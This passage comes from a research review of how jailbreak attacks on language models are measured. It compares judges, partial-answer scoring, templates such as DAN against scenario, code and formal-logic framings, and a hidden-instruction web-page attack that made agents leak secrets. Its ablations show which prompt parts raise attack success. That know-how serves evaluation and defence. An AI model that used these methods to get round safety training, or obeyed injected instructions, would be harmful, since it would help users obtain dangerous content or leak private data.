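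This interval treats the prompts as fixed. When two prompts represent a framing, as with program execution in 2023, more requests only make the estimate for those two prompts more precise. To draw conclusions about the framing itself, researchers need several independently written prompts and an interval that accounts for the variation between them.

### Which judge

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three open-weight models with three judges. A keyword rule counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier estimated the risk of each response. A language model, Qwen3-30B, gave refusals zero and scored other answers from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing they were. Scores above 0.5 counted as successes.

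Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the keyword rule, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3. Of the 50 Vicuna responses the researchers read, 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or providing harmful content.

For DeepInception, the keyword rule gave a success rate of 66%, the classifier 0% and Qwen3 37.3%. Compared with Qwen3, the classifier gave a much higher rate for translation and a much lower one for nested fiction. Researchers who relied on the classifier would conclude that DeepInception never works. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the responses, so they could not establish which judge was right.

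Chen and colleagues compared 19 judges on attacks against Vicuna-7B. PAIR's success rate ranged from 2% to 98% depending on the judge. Two judges gave low rates to nearly every attack, but even without them the range was 18% to 98%. DeepInception scored 48 points lower than GPTFUZZER with Qwen-2.5 as judge (32% against 80%), but 38 points higher with a pattern-matching rule (70% against 32%). With each of the other 17 judges, the two attacks' rates were within 15 points of each other. GPTFUZZER had the higher rate with 13 of the 19 judges. A study that used only Qwen-2.5 or only the pattern-matching rule would therefore have reported a much larger difference between the two attacks than most judges produced.

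Framing can affect the judge as well as the model. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took harmful responses that judges had correctly identified and added harmless text around them, leaving the harmful part unchanged. Introducing the response as a villain's dialogue in a novel made three small general-purpose models reverse 41% to 60% of their verdicts, and an educational introduction made them reverse 31% to 81%. A classifier trained to recognise harmful responses reversed only 1.5% of its verdicts under either framing.

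Gao tested only small general-purpose models as judges, with an untuned scoring prompt, and two of them had correctly identified just 16 and 47 harmful responses to begin with. Stronger judges may do better. But role-play prompts tend to produce fictional answers, so a judge with this weakness would underestimate the success rate of role-play attacks in particular.

The effect on a comparison follows from a simple formula in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. With one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

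(true rate × share of real successes the judge detects) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures the judge wrongly accepts)

Suppose that two framings both have a true success rate of 50%, and that the judge is right 80% of the time on each. For the first framing, the judge detects 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. For the second, it detects 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though the true rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues use the judge's detection and false-acceptance rates to show how equally safe models can appear different.

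Gao suggests multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. This removes false successes but doesn't add back the real ones the judge missed. A full correction needs both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, estimated separately for each framing from human labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) gives some evidence that automated judges' error rates change with the attack. The researchers compared four judges with 6,642 human labels covering five attack methods and four models, and report that accuracy often fell close to chance. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals, so the four judges would probably do much better on an ordinary mix of responses.

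They also examined Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request. An unusually large share of its apparent success came from harmless responses that judges wrongly counted as successes. More attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would count an attack as successful on about 39.5% of requests after 50 independent attempts at each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

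### Partial answers

A model may refuse to write instructions but still describe the main techniques. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tested how much such answers matter, using 3,312 prompts across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their judge graded each response from 0 to 3:

- 0 for a full refusal
- 1 for a refusal that reveals some specific details
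- 2 for an answer that gives most of the requested information
- 3 for full compliance

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found an ASR of 22.6% when they counted only level 3 as success. They then scored each response as its level divided by three, and the average score was 52.7%. They describe this as 2.3 times the vulnerability, but the second figure is a mean score, while the ASR is a share of attempts. A model that always gave most of the information but never all of it would have an ASR of zero and an average score of 67%.

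We can use the published breakdown to calculate success rates at other cut-offs. It lists 28.7% full refusals, 41.7% leaks and 22.6% full compliance, which leaves 7% unaccounted for. The weighted score equals 52.7% only if the leaks are all level 2 and the remaining 7% are level 1. In that case, 64.3% of responses gave most or all of the information, and 71.3% gave at least some.

The choice also affects which model seems most sensitive to framing. The table compares direct requests with four framings that claim a legitimate purpose, such as research or fiction.

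| Model | Direct, yes or no | Framed, yes or no | Direct, weighted | Framed, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2% | 7% | 7% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 3% | 7% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 33% | 21% | 72% |

The framings raised attack success by five points on GPT-5 and 22 on Gemini when each attempt was scored as yes or no. The increases were 55 and 51 points with a weighted score, which made GPT-5 appear the most affected of the three models rather than fairly resistant.

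Two scenario types in the study can also be compared within each model, though it has no template jailbreaks. Pseudocode requests scored 35 points higher than fiction on GPT-5 and 19 higher on Claude, but four lower on Gemini. The pseudocode prompts also claimed a security purpose and asked for euphemistic wording, so these differences aren't due to the code format alone.

The weighted scores are probably too high as a measure of harmful compliance. The judge received the category of harm but not the original request. Some framings changed the question, for example from how to commit a crime to how to detect one, so the judge may have graded ordinary safety advice as a leak. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested, although its grades agreed with manual grading on 91 of 100 responses.

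Dhahbi and Thimmaraju argue that one run per prompt is enough, because 91.9% of the combinations they repeated ten times varied by at most one level. But only 48.9% received the same level every time, and if only full compliance counts as success, a change from level 2 to level 3 turns a failure into a success.

### The checks on a published table

*Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (Pathade, 2025) reports success rates of 89.6% for role-play, 81.4% for logic traps, 76.2% for encoding tricks and 68.7% for multi-turn conversations. The rates come from more than 1,400 prompts tested on GPT-4, Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna. The paper provides hardly any of the information needed to rank the framings by these rates.

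Pathade collected finished prompts from jailbreak sites, forums and academic datasets and then sorted them by framing, so the categories probably contain different requests. This could greatly affect the comparison, because success was 85.5% for political content and 58.3% for malicious code. If 30% of the role-play prompts were about politics and the same share of the logic prompts were about malicious code instead, that alone would account for the eight-point gap between the two framings. The paper also has no direct-request baseline, though the political prompts included requests for campaign advice, which ChatGPT had answered without any jailbreak in 2023.

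It also doesn't give the number of prompts in each category. If each category had 350 prompts, with one result per prompt, the eight-point gap would be larger than sampling error. With 350 role-play prompts and 50 logic traps, the 95% interval would extend about 11 points on either side of the gap, so it would include zero.

Pathade also doesn't report the number of attempts. A successful jailbreak of GPT-4 took just under 17 minutes on average, according to Pathade, which suggests that some prompts needed several tries or revisions. Pathade scored responses by combining trigger words, a GPT-based grader and a measure of how much a response differs from typical refusals, but reports no check of this combination against human labels. A useless answer can still contain trigger words or differ from a typical refusal.

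The paper also doesn't make clear whether partial refusals, in which the model starts to refuse and then gives harmful content, count as successful attacks. It lists them as 34% of its failure patterns. It says there are five such patterns but lists four, which add up to 89%.

Even with all these details, readers could not calculate D for any one model from the table, because it pools the four models within each category. It also does not separate scenarios from templates. Many role-play prompts on public jailbreak sites are themselves templates, so the 89.6% probably covers both.

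## Templates and scenario prompts compared on later models

Several large tests since 2025 provide evidence on whether models that resist templates comply with complex scenarios, though researchers mostly ran them to answer other questions. The most useful comparison, between two of these tests, suggests that GPT-4o does resist templates but comply with complex scenarios. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it answers, complies with both kinds of prompt.

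### Benchmarks that include both

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, tested 11 jailbreak methods on four models from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. The methods include DAN prompts from public sites, DeepInception's nested story, and CodeAttack and CodeChameleon, which turn the request into a coding task. Most of the rest rephrase the request, split it across several turns or show the model examples of compliance. The researchers wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories, and also sent each one directly as a baseline.

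Their judge counts a response as a success only if it completely answers the original question. It splits the response into small pieces, keeps those relevant to the question, revises this selection until it stops improving, and decides whether the remaining text answers it. To test the judge, the researchers collected 330 responses from GPT-4o mini that contained no refusal phrase and labelled them by hand. The published error rates imply that 73 of these (22%) were complete answers.

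The full judge agreed with the human labels on 97% of the responses. A smaller, cheaper version, which scored the main experiment, agreed on 95% and counted 75 successes, very close to the true number. A judge from JailbreakRadar, an earlier benchmark, overcounted, with 305. StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, missed most of the real successes. It found 26% of them when GPT-4o mini did the scoring and none when the more capable GPT-5.1 did.

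Strict judging matters for this comparison because a complicated prompt can produce a long, cooperative answer that doesn't address the original request. In one of the paper's examples, a CodeChameleon prompt asked for a hateful book. The model completed the program but filled it with generic steps for planning, writing and editing a book. A judge that checks only for cooperation would count this as a successful jailbreak.

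Success rates fell on newer models, most clearly within a single model series. Huang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to better safety training, but part of it may come from how they built the prompts. When a method needed a model to write its prompts, they used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini, then sent the same prompts to all 12 models. PAIR normally revises its prompt in response to the target's answers, so prompts revised against GPT-4o mini are at a disadvantage on newer models. This should matter less for DAN, DeepInception and the two code methods, which mostly use fixed text. Some smaller models also couldn't follow the longer prompts, so a low success rate doesn't always mean good safety training.

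The paper shows the rates for each method and model in a heatmap, but its written analysis doesn't compare DAN with the scenario and code methods. It singles out methods that restate, split up or repeatedly revise the request, which did much worse than their original papers had reported. Their final prompts often no longer quite matched the original request, so the model's answers didn't address it. DAN, a template, leaves the request intact, and DeepInception, a scenario, mostly does too, so a strict judge should lower both their rates less, without favouring either.

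DAN also represents only a narrow range of templates, and the experiment used one prompt per question for each method, so DAN's rate could easily understate how effective templates can be.

The MLCommons benchmark tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. It can't show the pattern either, because it puts role-play and templates in one category and reports results by attack category only for all eight models combined. Maple and colleagues are withholding the results for individual models until they can give margins of error.

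They do report that the three smallest models gave about 21 percentage points more unsafe answers under attack. Since the overall increase was 7.57 points, the average change for the five larger models must have been about zero. The framing may still have affected the larger models. If templates made them refuse more and scenarios made them comply more, the two effects would cancel in the average.

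The 21-point figure may also be slightly too high, because the team chose the attack settings that worked best on three models, one of which, Qwen 2.5 7B, was among the three small models in the benchmark. Like the JailMeter researchers, they sometimes could not reproduce the success rates in the original attack papers, and they cite differing definitions of success as one reason.

### One scenario with parts removed

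*The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Max with its own scenario prompt. The researchers used 32 harmful questions, which the abstract wrongly describes as types of jailbreak attack. They put each question into six versions of the prompt, in English and in Chinese, and ran every version 25 times on each model, which gave 38,400 responses. Two reviewers read each response and counted it as a success only if it contained concrete harmful content.

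The complete prompt has four parts:

- a setting and a character for the model to play
- harmless questions before and after the harmful one
- a "two sides" instruction, which asks for opposing arguments or for unacceptable examples alongside acceptable ones
- guide words, which tell the model to begin or end its answer with a set polite phrase

Four of the other versions each leave out one part, and the last contains only the question. The table gives the average of the English and Chinese success rates.

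| Version | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt | 35% | 77% | 78% | 84% |
| No setting or character | 19% | 52% | 75% | 59% |
| No harmless questions | 27% | 75% | 83% | 78% |
| No two-sides instruction | 18% | 32% | 41% | 29% |
| No guide words | 46% | 58% | 72% | 64% |
| Question alone | 3% | 13% | 10% | 1% |

Qwen-Max refused nearly every direct question, yet it complied with the complete prompt more often than any other model. How often a model refuses direct questions is evidently a poor guide to how it will respond to a scenario.

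Removing the two-sides instruction had the largest effect in seven of the eight combinations of model and language. The exception was GPT-4o in English, where the setting and character mattered more. Huang, Yang and colleagues think that the request for balance disguises the harmful intent and makes the task look like neutral analysis. A simpler reason may be that the instruction asks for unacceptable examples, so the harmful text becomes part of the answer. Without that instruction, the model can satisfy the rest of the prompt with general advice, which the reviewers would mark as a failure.

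Two of the parts helped on some models and hurt on others. Without the guide words, success fell by 15 to 26 percentage points on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, depending on the language. On GPT-4o it rose from 39% to 56% in Chinese and from 32% to 35% in English. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that an agreeable opening made the older GPT-4 much more compliant, so OpenAI may have since trained its models to treat such instructions as a warning sign. Huang, Yang and colleagues suggest that polite, explicit instructions activate GPT-4o's safety training. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

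Removing the setting and character from the Gemini prompt lowered success from 79% to 56% in English but raised it from 77% to 94% in Chinese. A ranking of these parts may therefore not hold for other models, or even for the same model in another language.

Repeating each question 25 times gives a good estimate of how a model handles that question, but with only 32 questions, small gaps could be due to the choice of questions. An example is the two-point gap between the first and third rows for DeepSeek-R1. The order of the models also depended on the topic. With the complete prompt, GPT-4o had the lowest success rate in four of the six categories, but DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest for sexual content and Gemini for privacy violations. The published rates imply that these two categories contain one and three questions, respectively.

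The study has no template condition, so it can show only half of the pattern. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) has the same limitation. It adds scenarios to existing attacks and compares the results with the original versions. The scenarios change the harmful request but not the attack's procedure. Almost every set of scenarios from open-weight models raised attack success on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, scenarios from the model Ministral raised PAIR's success rate by 27.5 percentage points.

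This is good evidence that scenarios still matter on fairly recent models, but the researchers used scenarios to which models already seemed vulnerable, so a typical scenario would probably help less. The gains were also largest for attacks that can explore several scenarios, and some of the benefit may come from having more options to try. One of the original attacks, DeepInception, already uses a scenario, so its result concerns whether a better-chosen scenario helps, not whether a scenario beats a template.

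### DeepSeek's test of 2,232 templates

DeepSeek tested jailbreak templates on its own models and several competitors'. It combined 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, with templates chosen at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o then sorted each answer into one of three groups: unsafe answers, which break ethical or safety standards; refusals, which are mechanical or irrelevant rejections; and safe answers, which respond to the question and warn about the risk.

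The table gives unsafe answers and refusals as percentages of all answers. The rest are safe answers, so refusals can fall without unsafe answers rising.

| Model | Unsafe, direct | Unsafe, template | Refused, direct | Refused, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
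| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

Templates raised the share of R1's answers that were unsafe from about 25% to 86%. The share rose only to 36% for V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model but without R1's training in long reasoning. The two models' later training also differs in other ways, so long-reasoning training may not explain the whole gap.

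GPT-4o responded very differently, with unsafe answers rising by eight percentage points and refusals by 40. Most of the change came from questions that it had previously answered safely and now refused. OpenAI's o1 showed a similar pattern, with unsafe answers rising by three points and refusals by 29. Both models seem to have detected many of the templates, or at least to have responded to them much more cautiously.

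The rows for DeepSeek's models without the filter are not directly comparable with those for Claude, o1 and GPT-4o because, according to DeepSeek, the figures for other companies' models include any external safeguards those companies use. DeepSeek's own filter checks each user message against a list of keywords. If there is a match, V3 reviews the conversation and decides whether to retract the answer.

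With this filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to template prompts (4.3%) than to direct questions (8.5%). Templates may contain more words from the keyword list, and the reviewing model's instructions also mention jailbreaks and role-play, which could explain the difference. The low rate is a result for DeepSeek's service and provides little evidence about R1 itself, because downloaded copies of the model don't include the filter.

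DeepSeek doesn't describe how the templates are built. Some may contain a persona or a short scene with a slot for the question, so this tests reusable text, not necessarily text without a scenario.

### GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 side by side

Huang, Yang and colleagues and DeepSeek each tested GPT-4o and R1 with equal numbers of Chinese and English questions. Comparing each model's increase over its own direct-request baseline is a rough substitute for the missing experiment comparing templates with scenario prompts.

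| Model | Increase with templates | Increase with the complete scenario prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 points | 32 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 points | 64 points |

The scenario had four times as much effect as the templates on GPT-4o, but the two had almost the same effect on R1, so only GPT-4o shows the pattern by this measure. The GPT-4o result is consistent with the *TeleAI-Safety* benchmark, where the nested story succeeded on GPT-4o mini 42 percentage points more often than mutated templates did.

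The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different questions, and people judged one set of answers while GPT-4o judged the other, including its own. DeepSeek also averaged over randomly chosen templates, whereas Huang, Yang and colleagues designed one prompt to be as effective as possible. The gap between scenarios and templates on GPT-4o might shrink if the best template replaced the average one. But these problems affect both models, so they don't easily explain why the gap is large on GPT-4o and nearly absent on R1.

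Huang, Yang and colleagues used R1 through DeepSeek's official API, and 77% of their complete prompts succeeded. Either DeepSeek's filter did not cover the API, or the scenario got past a filter that stopped nearly all the templates. In the second case, R1 without the filter is vulnerable to both kinds of prompt, but the filtered service would be a very strong example of a system that resists templates but not scenarios.

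There is less evidence about the other models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-Max were weak against the scenario, but neither test tried templates on them. Qwen2.5 72B resisted DeepSeek's templates fairly well, but that is a different model from Qwen-Max. OpenAI's o1 seems to resist both kinds of prompt. Templates barely increased its unsafe answers in DeepSeek's test, and in *TeleAI-Safety* the nested story worked on it less often than mutated templates did.

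### Old templates that still work

Even famous templates work on some models. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small language model from the same university. The students had two hours each, worked mostly in Italian, and produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. DAN prompts, which first appeared around the start of 2023, worked in 7 of 22 conversations (32%), compared with 7 of 110 conversations (6%) that used no jailbreak technique.

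The impersonation and fictional scenario family, which includes role-play, succeeded 15% of the time, and the family that includes logic problems and indirect coding tasks succeeded 13% of the time. The old template did about twice as well as these broader scenario families, the opposite of the expected pattern.

However, only 22 conversations used DAN, so its 95% interval runs from about 16% to 53%. The students also chose which techniques to use on which tasks. Most conversations combined several techniques, so the families overlap.

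The tasks are a bigger problem for the comparison. Some involved getting the model to reveal a secret word or its system prompt, and DAN's seven successes include at least one of each. Revealing either breaks an instruction that the researchers wrote into the system prompt, which is different from producing content that a developer trained the model to refuse. Minerva had probably also been trained much less against DAN than ChatGPT had. The result shows that an old template can still work on a model whose developers may never have prepared for it.

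DAN's success may have come partly from its instructions rather than its character. Giarrusso and colleagues classify it as a mix of fictional framing and techniques that set the model's goals against each other. One such technique, prefix injection, often tells the model how to begin its answer. It succeeded in 31% of the conversations that used it, almost the same rate as DAN.

A second test used old templates on much newer models, but for indirect prompt injection. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, built an agent that could search the web and read a fictional company's private documents. The user asked it only to summarize a web page, but the page contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up a secret and send it to an outside server. Success here means that the model obeyed the page's instructions,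 rather than that it wrote something harmful.

The researchers wrapped these instructions in 89 jailbreak templates, with 12 variations of each, and tried every combination once on 28 models. xAI's Grok-4 sent out the secret in 72.4% of cases. The next most vulnerable model did so in 29.1%, and 15 models did so in less than 2%. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano and four others never did.

Several of the most effective templates had been public since at least 2023. The best ones worked on up to 30% of the models (about eight of 28) with their wording unchanged. Old templates still worked in late 2025, but mainly on a minority of models from a few companies.

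The variations also provide some evidence on whether the models had learned to recognise the exact text of old templates. If they had, rewriting the templates should have made them more effective, as it did on ChatGPT after the November 2023 update. Here the unchanged templates had the highest success rate, at just over 12%, and the rate fell as the rewriting got heavier. But the rewriting also garbled the hidden instructions, which an agent has to follow exactly to send the secret to the right address, and that alone could have lowered the rate.

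Rall and colleagues don't describe testing the hidden instructions without a template. Grok-4 might have obeyed them anyway, in which case the old templates added little. Results from this test also don't carry over well to ordinary jailbreaks. Grok-3-mini followed only 4.5% of the injected instructions, but mutated templates succeeded on it 61% of the time in *TeleAI-Safety*.

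## Requests written as code or formal logic

Mismatched generalization alone may explain why a model refuses a question but answers it inside a program. In the strongest version of this explanation, safety examples are mostly plain questions, while the model reads code and formal logic fluently, so it can work out what a program asks for without recognising that it should refuse. This gap between the model's abilities and its safety training could grow as developers keep training models to program better.

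If an unfamiliar form alone is enough to jailbreak a model, requests it can still understand should succeed more often the less they look like questions, even without an instruction pushing it to comply. Safety training on harmful code prompts should also remove most of the effect. The experiments partly support this explanation, but in most of them the code also gives the model a different task, which could account for some of the effect.

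### Hiding the request inside a program

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of this argument. The researchers turned 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, into unfinished programs. Each program stores the request, has the model write a function that recovers it, and leaves space for the answer. Attacks succeeded more often as the stored text looked less like English. Average success on eight models was 51% when the request was stored as a whole sentence, 68% when it was stored as separate words in order, and 78% when those words were in reverse order.

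The averages combine very different results across models. Reversing the words raised success by about 50 percentage points on Claude 2 and two versions of GPT-4, but lowered it on the other five models. Ren and colleagues found that smaller models often treated the first word as the whole task. On GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and CodeLlama 70B, requests written as whole sentences already succeeded at least 89% of the time, so disguising the words could raise success only a little.

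Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025, *BreakFun*) and Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026, *MultiCodeAttack*) later reran the comparison on newer models while testing their own attacks. The table averages their published rates.

| Test | Whole sentence | Words in order | Words reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 models | 51% | 68% | 78% |
| BreakFun retest, 7 local models | 40% | 47% | 41% |
| BreakFun retest, 5 commercial services | 30% | 29% | 76% |
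| MultiCodeAttack retest, 8 models | 41% | 43% | 40% |

The commercial services provide the best evidence here that unfamiliar form matters, because success more than doubles while the overall task stays nearly the same. But these services may also screen prompts with separate filters, and a reversed list of words could get past a filter that would have caught the sentence, so the result may not reflect the models' safety training. The last row shows no trend, since reversing the words raised success on GPT-4o from 21% to 44% but lowered it on GPT-3.5 from 61% to 5%.

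CodeAttack now rarely works on some commercial models. In a 2026 test, it succeeded on 6% of requests to GPT-5 Chat and 4% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. CodeChameleon, which also puts the request in a coding task, succeeded on 94% and 70% of the same requests, respectively. Both are fixed templates, so developers may have trained their models on CodeAttack but not on CodeChameleon. If so, the safety training covered a particular code prompt but not code prompts in general.

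### Code compared with other disguises

Most of these rates come from researchers presenting their own attack. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is more neutral because its benchmark, MalwareBench, compares 11 existing methods. The researchers wrote 320 requests for malicious software, applied every method to each, and sent the resulting 3,520 prompts to 29 models. Three language models scored the responses from 0 for a refusal to 4 for a detailed answer with working code.

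Code injection ranked second of the 11 methods, with an average score of 1.88 and a refusal rate of 37%. Harmless rewording, which replaces the openly malicious words and leaves the request in ordinary English, ranked first, with a score of 2.25 and a refusal rate of 32%. DeepInception's nested story ranked ninth by score, at 1.34. In the paper's written analysis, second place goes to a method that hides the letters of the request in harmless sentences, but in its tables that method is fifth by score and fourth by refusals.

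Li and colleagues give direct-request results for only 12 of the 29 models. The next table covers only those 12, with each method's average recalculated from the published figures.

| Prompt | Refusals | Average score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 61% | 1.45 |
| Harmless rewording | 34% | 2.23 |
| Code injection | 37% | 2.10 |
| Nested story | 52% | 1.41 |
| Cipher conversation | 80% | 0.34 |

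Code injection clearly helped, while the nested story reduced refusals without producing more harmful answers. Across all 11 methods, the average score on these models was 1.42, slightly below the score for direct requests. In the abstract, refusals fall from 60.93% to 39.92% under attack, but in the tables the second figure is 49.65%, averaged over all 29 models.

Harmless rewording scored higher than code injection on 20 of the 29 models, so an unfamiliar form isn't necessary for a jailbreak. It isn't sufficient either, since models refused requests written in the cipher more often than direct requests. The rewording scores may be inflated, however, because replacing the malicious words can change what the request asks for. In one published example, the new version no longer mentions that some websites are malicious, which leaves a fairly ordinary network administration task.

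MalwareBench is also an unusual setting for testing code framings because every request already asks for software. A program is therefore a less surprising place for these requests than for a question about fraud. The code injection method comes from earlier work that splits sensitive words into pieces, so it also disguises the wording. Its second place shows that one code framing can compete with other disguises, but not that the programming syntax makes it effective.

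### Complete programs and the instructions around them

BreakFun leaves the request in plain English. The prompt shows the model a harmless-looking program and asks what it would print, so the model has to invent the harmful content to complete the output. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas tested this kind of simulated execution on 13 models with requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories of harm. Three people checked every response, and an answer that swapped in a harmless topic counted as a failure.

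The average success rate was 89%, with about 98% on seven locally run models and 78% on six commercial services. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 25%, accounts for about half of that gap, and the other five services averaged 89%. The local models were also mostly much smaller, so the remaining difference could come from the models themselves or from the companies' extra safeguards. The researchers wrote a separate version of the program for each category of harm, so these rates are for tailored prompts rather than one fixed text.

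On the 12 models where both attacks could run, BreakFun averaged a 94% success rate and the best version of CodeAttack averaged 56%. This weighs against the idea that distance from plain English drives success, because BreakFun's request is easier to read. When the researchers removed the program from the prompt but kept the rest, success on three local models fell from 94% to 35%. Removing the program also removes the task of working out its output, so the drop does not prove that the code itself matters.

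Liang, Huang and Chen renamed the coverage explanation "safety generalization lag" in *CodeMimicry* (September 2026). In their attack, one language model writes an unfinished program around each request, and the target model gets a fixed instruction to complete it. If that fails, the attacking model revises the program, for up to five attempts in all. Across 50 AdvBench requests and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack succeeded 75.5% of the time on the first attempt and 96.25% within five.

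The first-attempt figure is the better comparison with fixed templates, which presumably had one attempt each. CodeChameleon averaged about 85% in the same test. Much of the new method's lead therefore comes from retries.

Liang and colleagues also varied the instruction around the code, using GPT-4o as the target. This is the most informative test in the paper.

| Text around the program | Success |
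|---|---|
| Full instruction | 90% |
| Reworded instruction | 72% |
| Instruction without its ban on refusing | 32% |
| Short request to complete the code | 40% |
| No instruction | 36% |

With only 50 requests, the last three rows are too close to rank. But the drop from 90% to 32% is large, and it came from removing only the language that forbids refusal. If an unfamiliar form were enough to jailbreak the model, removing that language should have made little difference. The 36% for code alone is probably well above GPT-4o's rate on direct requests, though the paper doesn't give one. Even that 36% isn't purely an effect of form, because an unfinished program can prompt the model to complete it without an explicit instruction.

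The attack also depends heavily on the programs' English comments and descriptions of what each function should do. When the researchers removed these, the success rate on three models fell from 90–98% to 20–26%. The models may have refused more often without this text, but the programs may also no longer have made clear what to write.

The paper's fine-tuning experiment tests the coverage explanation more directly. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 500 of their attack prompts, made from 50 requests, along with 100 harmless code samples. The attack's success rate on new requests fell from 90% to 62%. Closing a gap in coverage should have lowered it further, but 500 examples is a small training set, and the attacking model could still revise its programs when they failed. A larger set with more varied programs might have worked much better.

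Liang and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the internal numbers that represent a prompt as the model processes it. In Llama 3 8B, the activations for refused code prompts separated from those for harmless code around the middle layers, while those for successful attacks stayed close to harmless code. Shifting the activations towards those of refused prompts made the model refuse attacks that had worked, and shifting them the other way made it answer prompts it had refused. Results were similar in the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

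This could happen because the model reads the program without recognising the request as one to refuse. But the refused prompts were also code, so safety training had carried over to some programs. Pressure to complete the code could also keep the model's activations away from those associated with refusal. Either explanation could account for the measurements, which show only where in the model the successful attacks differ from the failed ones.

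### Changing the programming language

The choice of programming language affects how often an attack succeeds, but the effect differs between models. Some effect would be expected if safety training covers some languages better than others. Sun and colleagues tested an earlier attack, QueryAttack, with templates in seven programming languages, the database language SQL and a format resembling web addresses. Changing from Python to Java raised the success rate from 54% to 77% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it from 64% to 52% on GPT-4o. JavaScript templates succeeded on 16% of requests to GPT-4o.

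But JavaScript was the most successful of the nine formats on DeepSeek-Coder-7B. On Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B, every format succeeded at least 94% of the time. Ren and colleagues had found that using Go raised CodeAttack's success on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%. They attributed the increase to Go being less common than Python in training data. Rarity can't easily explain the 48-point gap between Python and JavaScript on GPT-4o, since both are extremely common. Each language also had its own template, so some of the differences may be due to the templates' wording.

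MultiCodeAttack searches through languages and repeatedly rewrites promising templates, with up to eight rounds of five variants for each request. It averaged 93% on eight models, compared with 73% for the best single QueryAttack format. Some of this gain comes from making many more attempts.

The researchers then removed parts of the system and tested it on requests for malicious code. Without templates in less common languages, success fell from 96% to 83% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 98% to 93% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 81% to 60% on Llama 2 13B. This modestly supports the coverage explanation, although the removal also left the system with nine starting templates instead of 14. Preventing the system from rewriting its templates reduced success further on two of the three models, to 77% on Qwen and 41% on Llama 2. Those rewrites change things like comments and layout, so small variations in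 the text sometimes mattered more than rare languages did.

Liang and colleagues found that the choice of programming language made almost no difference on Llama 3.3 70B. The attack success rate was 96% to 98% in Python, Julia, Go and Java, and Python needed the fewest attempts. These rates left little room for a rarer language to do better.

### Requests translated into formal logic

Formal logic allows a cleaner test because researchers can translate a request without building a program around it. In *Logic Jailbreak*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to translate 100 JailbreakBench requests into first-order logic, which uses symbols for objects, their properties and words such as "all" and "some". People then checked the translations. The finished prompt, called LogiBreak, contains a sentence claiming an academic context, the logical expression, and a closing instruction asking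 for a concrete plan.

They tested six models and included a direct-request baseline with the same number of attempts. The table gives the results with GPT-4 as judge.

| Model | Direct, 1 attempt | Logic, 1 attempt | Direct, 5 attempts | Logic, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 29% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 47% | 1% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4% | 54% | 7% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 45% | 13% | 70% |
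| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 35% | 0% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 41% | 1% | 63% |

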